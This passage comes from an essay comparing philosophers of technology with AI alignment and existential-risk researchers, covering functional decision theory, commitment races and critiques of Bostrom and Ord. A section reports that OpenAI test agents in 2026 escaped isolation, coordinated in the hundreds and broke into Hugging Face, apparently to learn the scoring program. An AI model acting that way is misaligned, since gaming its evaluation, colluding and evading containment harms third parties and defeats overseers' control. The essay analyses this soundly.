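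Hou and Green add that valuing extinction is absurd, because it would leave nobody to value anything. But valuing extinction can be consistent, just as the members of a club can consistently vote to dissolve it even though nobody will vote there afterwards. Jonas knew that logic alone would not establish a duty to exist, which is why he needed a philosophy of nature. Hou and Green also accept that their values are too abstract to judge a chatbot's answers by, so organisations would have to derive practical rules from them. The paper shows that an alignment argument can use Jonas, but it doesn't show that he has changed how anyone trains a model.

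The French collection *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2025) includes writers from both groups. Among its twenty chapters are one by Alombert and one by Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who co-wrote a book on making AI robustly beneficial. Hoang also helped found Tournesol, the video-rating association that Alombert had recommended. His chapter is about digital democracy, not AI systems escaping control, and the publisher presents the book as going beyond "transhumanist mythologies". The subject that connects Alombert and Hoang is recommendation algorithms, on which they already agreed.

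### Newcomb's problem twice

Both Dupuy and alignment researchers worked on Newcomb's problem, in which a person must choose between one box and two after a reliable predictor has filled them. Both recommend taking one box. Dupuy and Fourny assume that the predictor would have been right whatever the person had chosen. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares start from how the predictor could know, presumably by running a model of the person's reasoning. The person and the model are then like two pocket calculators doing the same sum, which give the same answer unless one is faulty, though neither causes the other's answer. The person should therefore choose as if deciding both answers.

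The two theories agree that Mary should pay Peter, the baker who hands over a loaf only if he expects her to pay. But Yudkowsky and Soares's theory also covers a baker who makes mistakes. Suppose Peter predicts correctly with probability p, and that buying a loaf is worth 1 to Mary while getting one free is worth 2. If she is someone who pays, she gets the loaf only when he is right, so her expected gain is p. If she is someone who doesn't pay, she gets it only when he is wrong, so her expected gain is 2(1 − p). Paying is better when p is above two thirds. The perfect prediction equilibrium can't provide this threshold because it assumes that predictions are never wrong.

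The theories disagree about deterrence. In the earlier game between an aggressor and a defender, perfect prediction ruled out retaliation, so the aggressor attacked and the defender surrendered. In Yudkowsky and Soares's approach, the outcome depends on what the defender would do if attacked. The defender gets 0 if the aggressor accurately predicts retaliation and doesn't attack, but −1 if the aggressor predicts surrender and attacks. The defender should therefore be someone who would retaliate. The threat then prevents an attack and never has to be carried out, so the defender doesn't need the accident that Dupuy added to make deterrence work.

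This is an advantage of their theory, but it does not solve the problem of conflict. The aggressor can reason the same way and resolve to attack no matter what he predicts the defender will do. The defender must then choose between surrender and mutual ruin. Alignment researchers call this a commitment race and have no agreed way to prevent it.

Neither group seems to have borrowed from the other. Both could start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article, which made Newcomb's problem famous. Dupuy wanted to understand how people deal with one another and with the future. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that could also guide machines. Accurate prediction is less far-fetched with machines, because one program can read another's code or run a copy of it.

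### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

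Alignment research explains the agents' behaviour best. A system that has learned to score well may pursue the score in ways its makers never intended, as when the boat in OpenAI's racing game circled in a lagoon. Information about the scoring program helps with almost any test, so seeking it fits the argument's third premise. None of the seven philosophers predicted anything so specific. But the alignment argument usually concerns a single system, and it doesn't explain as well why hundreds of agents acted together.

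It also does not explain why a company was running so many capable attackers behind barriers that failed. Ellul would point out that the test was one technique for controlling another. An ordinary security mistake would explain the failure just as well. Supporting Ellul's view would require evidence that OpenAI's staff wanted stronger barriers but gave them up because competitors were moving quickly.

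Anders would look at the division of labour. Each engineer may have understood one part of the test while nobody pictured what a thousand agents could do together. This is plausible, but only interviews with them could confirm it. Jonas is most useful on responsibility, which he would assign to the people who built and ran the agents. A court could reach the same conclusion under ordinary negligence law.

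### What each side finds missing in the other

Hecker objects that existential risk researchers want to save humanity but reason in a way that can't make sense of what humanity is. The researchers can reply that a firefighter doesn't need a theory of human nature to rescue people. That reply works for extinction, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers the loss of humanity's potential, and nobody can tell whether that potential has been lost without some idea of what it is.

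In *Endgame Philosophy*, another chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods attack the definition for counting too few disasters as existential. Bostrom calls a worldwide disaster "endurable" if humanity can eventually recover from it, and he includes a decade of rule by a Nazi-style regime, which he describes as extremely horrible. He also writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods want to start instead from people who need care and who already suffer from racism, poverty or colonial rule. They admit that existential philosophy alone will not stop a catastrophe. Their demand that researchers discuss the word "existential" is less persuasive, since in "existential risk" it only means that something's existence is at stake.

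Mitcham thinks Ord has turned philosophy into engineering but left out the engineers. The word "engineering" does not appear in the index of *The Precipice*. The title of a talk by Ord, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, could have come from Anders. In his book, Ord suggests pressing more lightly on the accelerator, while Mitcham wants more attention to the engineers who are pressing it. He recommends an argument by the philosopher Michael Davis that engineers should not plan more than two or three generations ahead, because they can't count on competent engineers to take over after that. Davis concludes that they should refuse to work on projects such as the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste store in Nevada. An engineer could follow this rule, but the waste would still have to be stored somewhere.

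David Leslie made a similar objection in his review of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He complained that Russell treats intelligence as an "engineering problem" when it is a limit on the human condition that calls for constant self-criticism. Leslie also cited AI's long record of failures as evidence against the book, and that part of the review has aged badly.

Gabriel and Ghazavi think that AI raises questions older technologies did not. People can ask whether an AI system is compassionate, or how it would be disposed to treat others in many different situations, which they would not ask about a car. A theory that puts AI in the same category as Heidegger's power plant on the Rhine does little to answer such questions. Heidegger, Ellul and Anders also do not explain how a particular system might come to act against its makers, what to change in its training, or how to check that the change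 worked.

Alignment researchers can also complain that the philosophers' claims are hard to correct. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out and offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. The nanotechnology he feared has not arrived, and by 2014 he had written a book about superintelligence. By contrast, when Heidegger saw the first photographs of the Earth from the Moon, he took them only as confirmation of what he already believed about technology.
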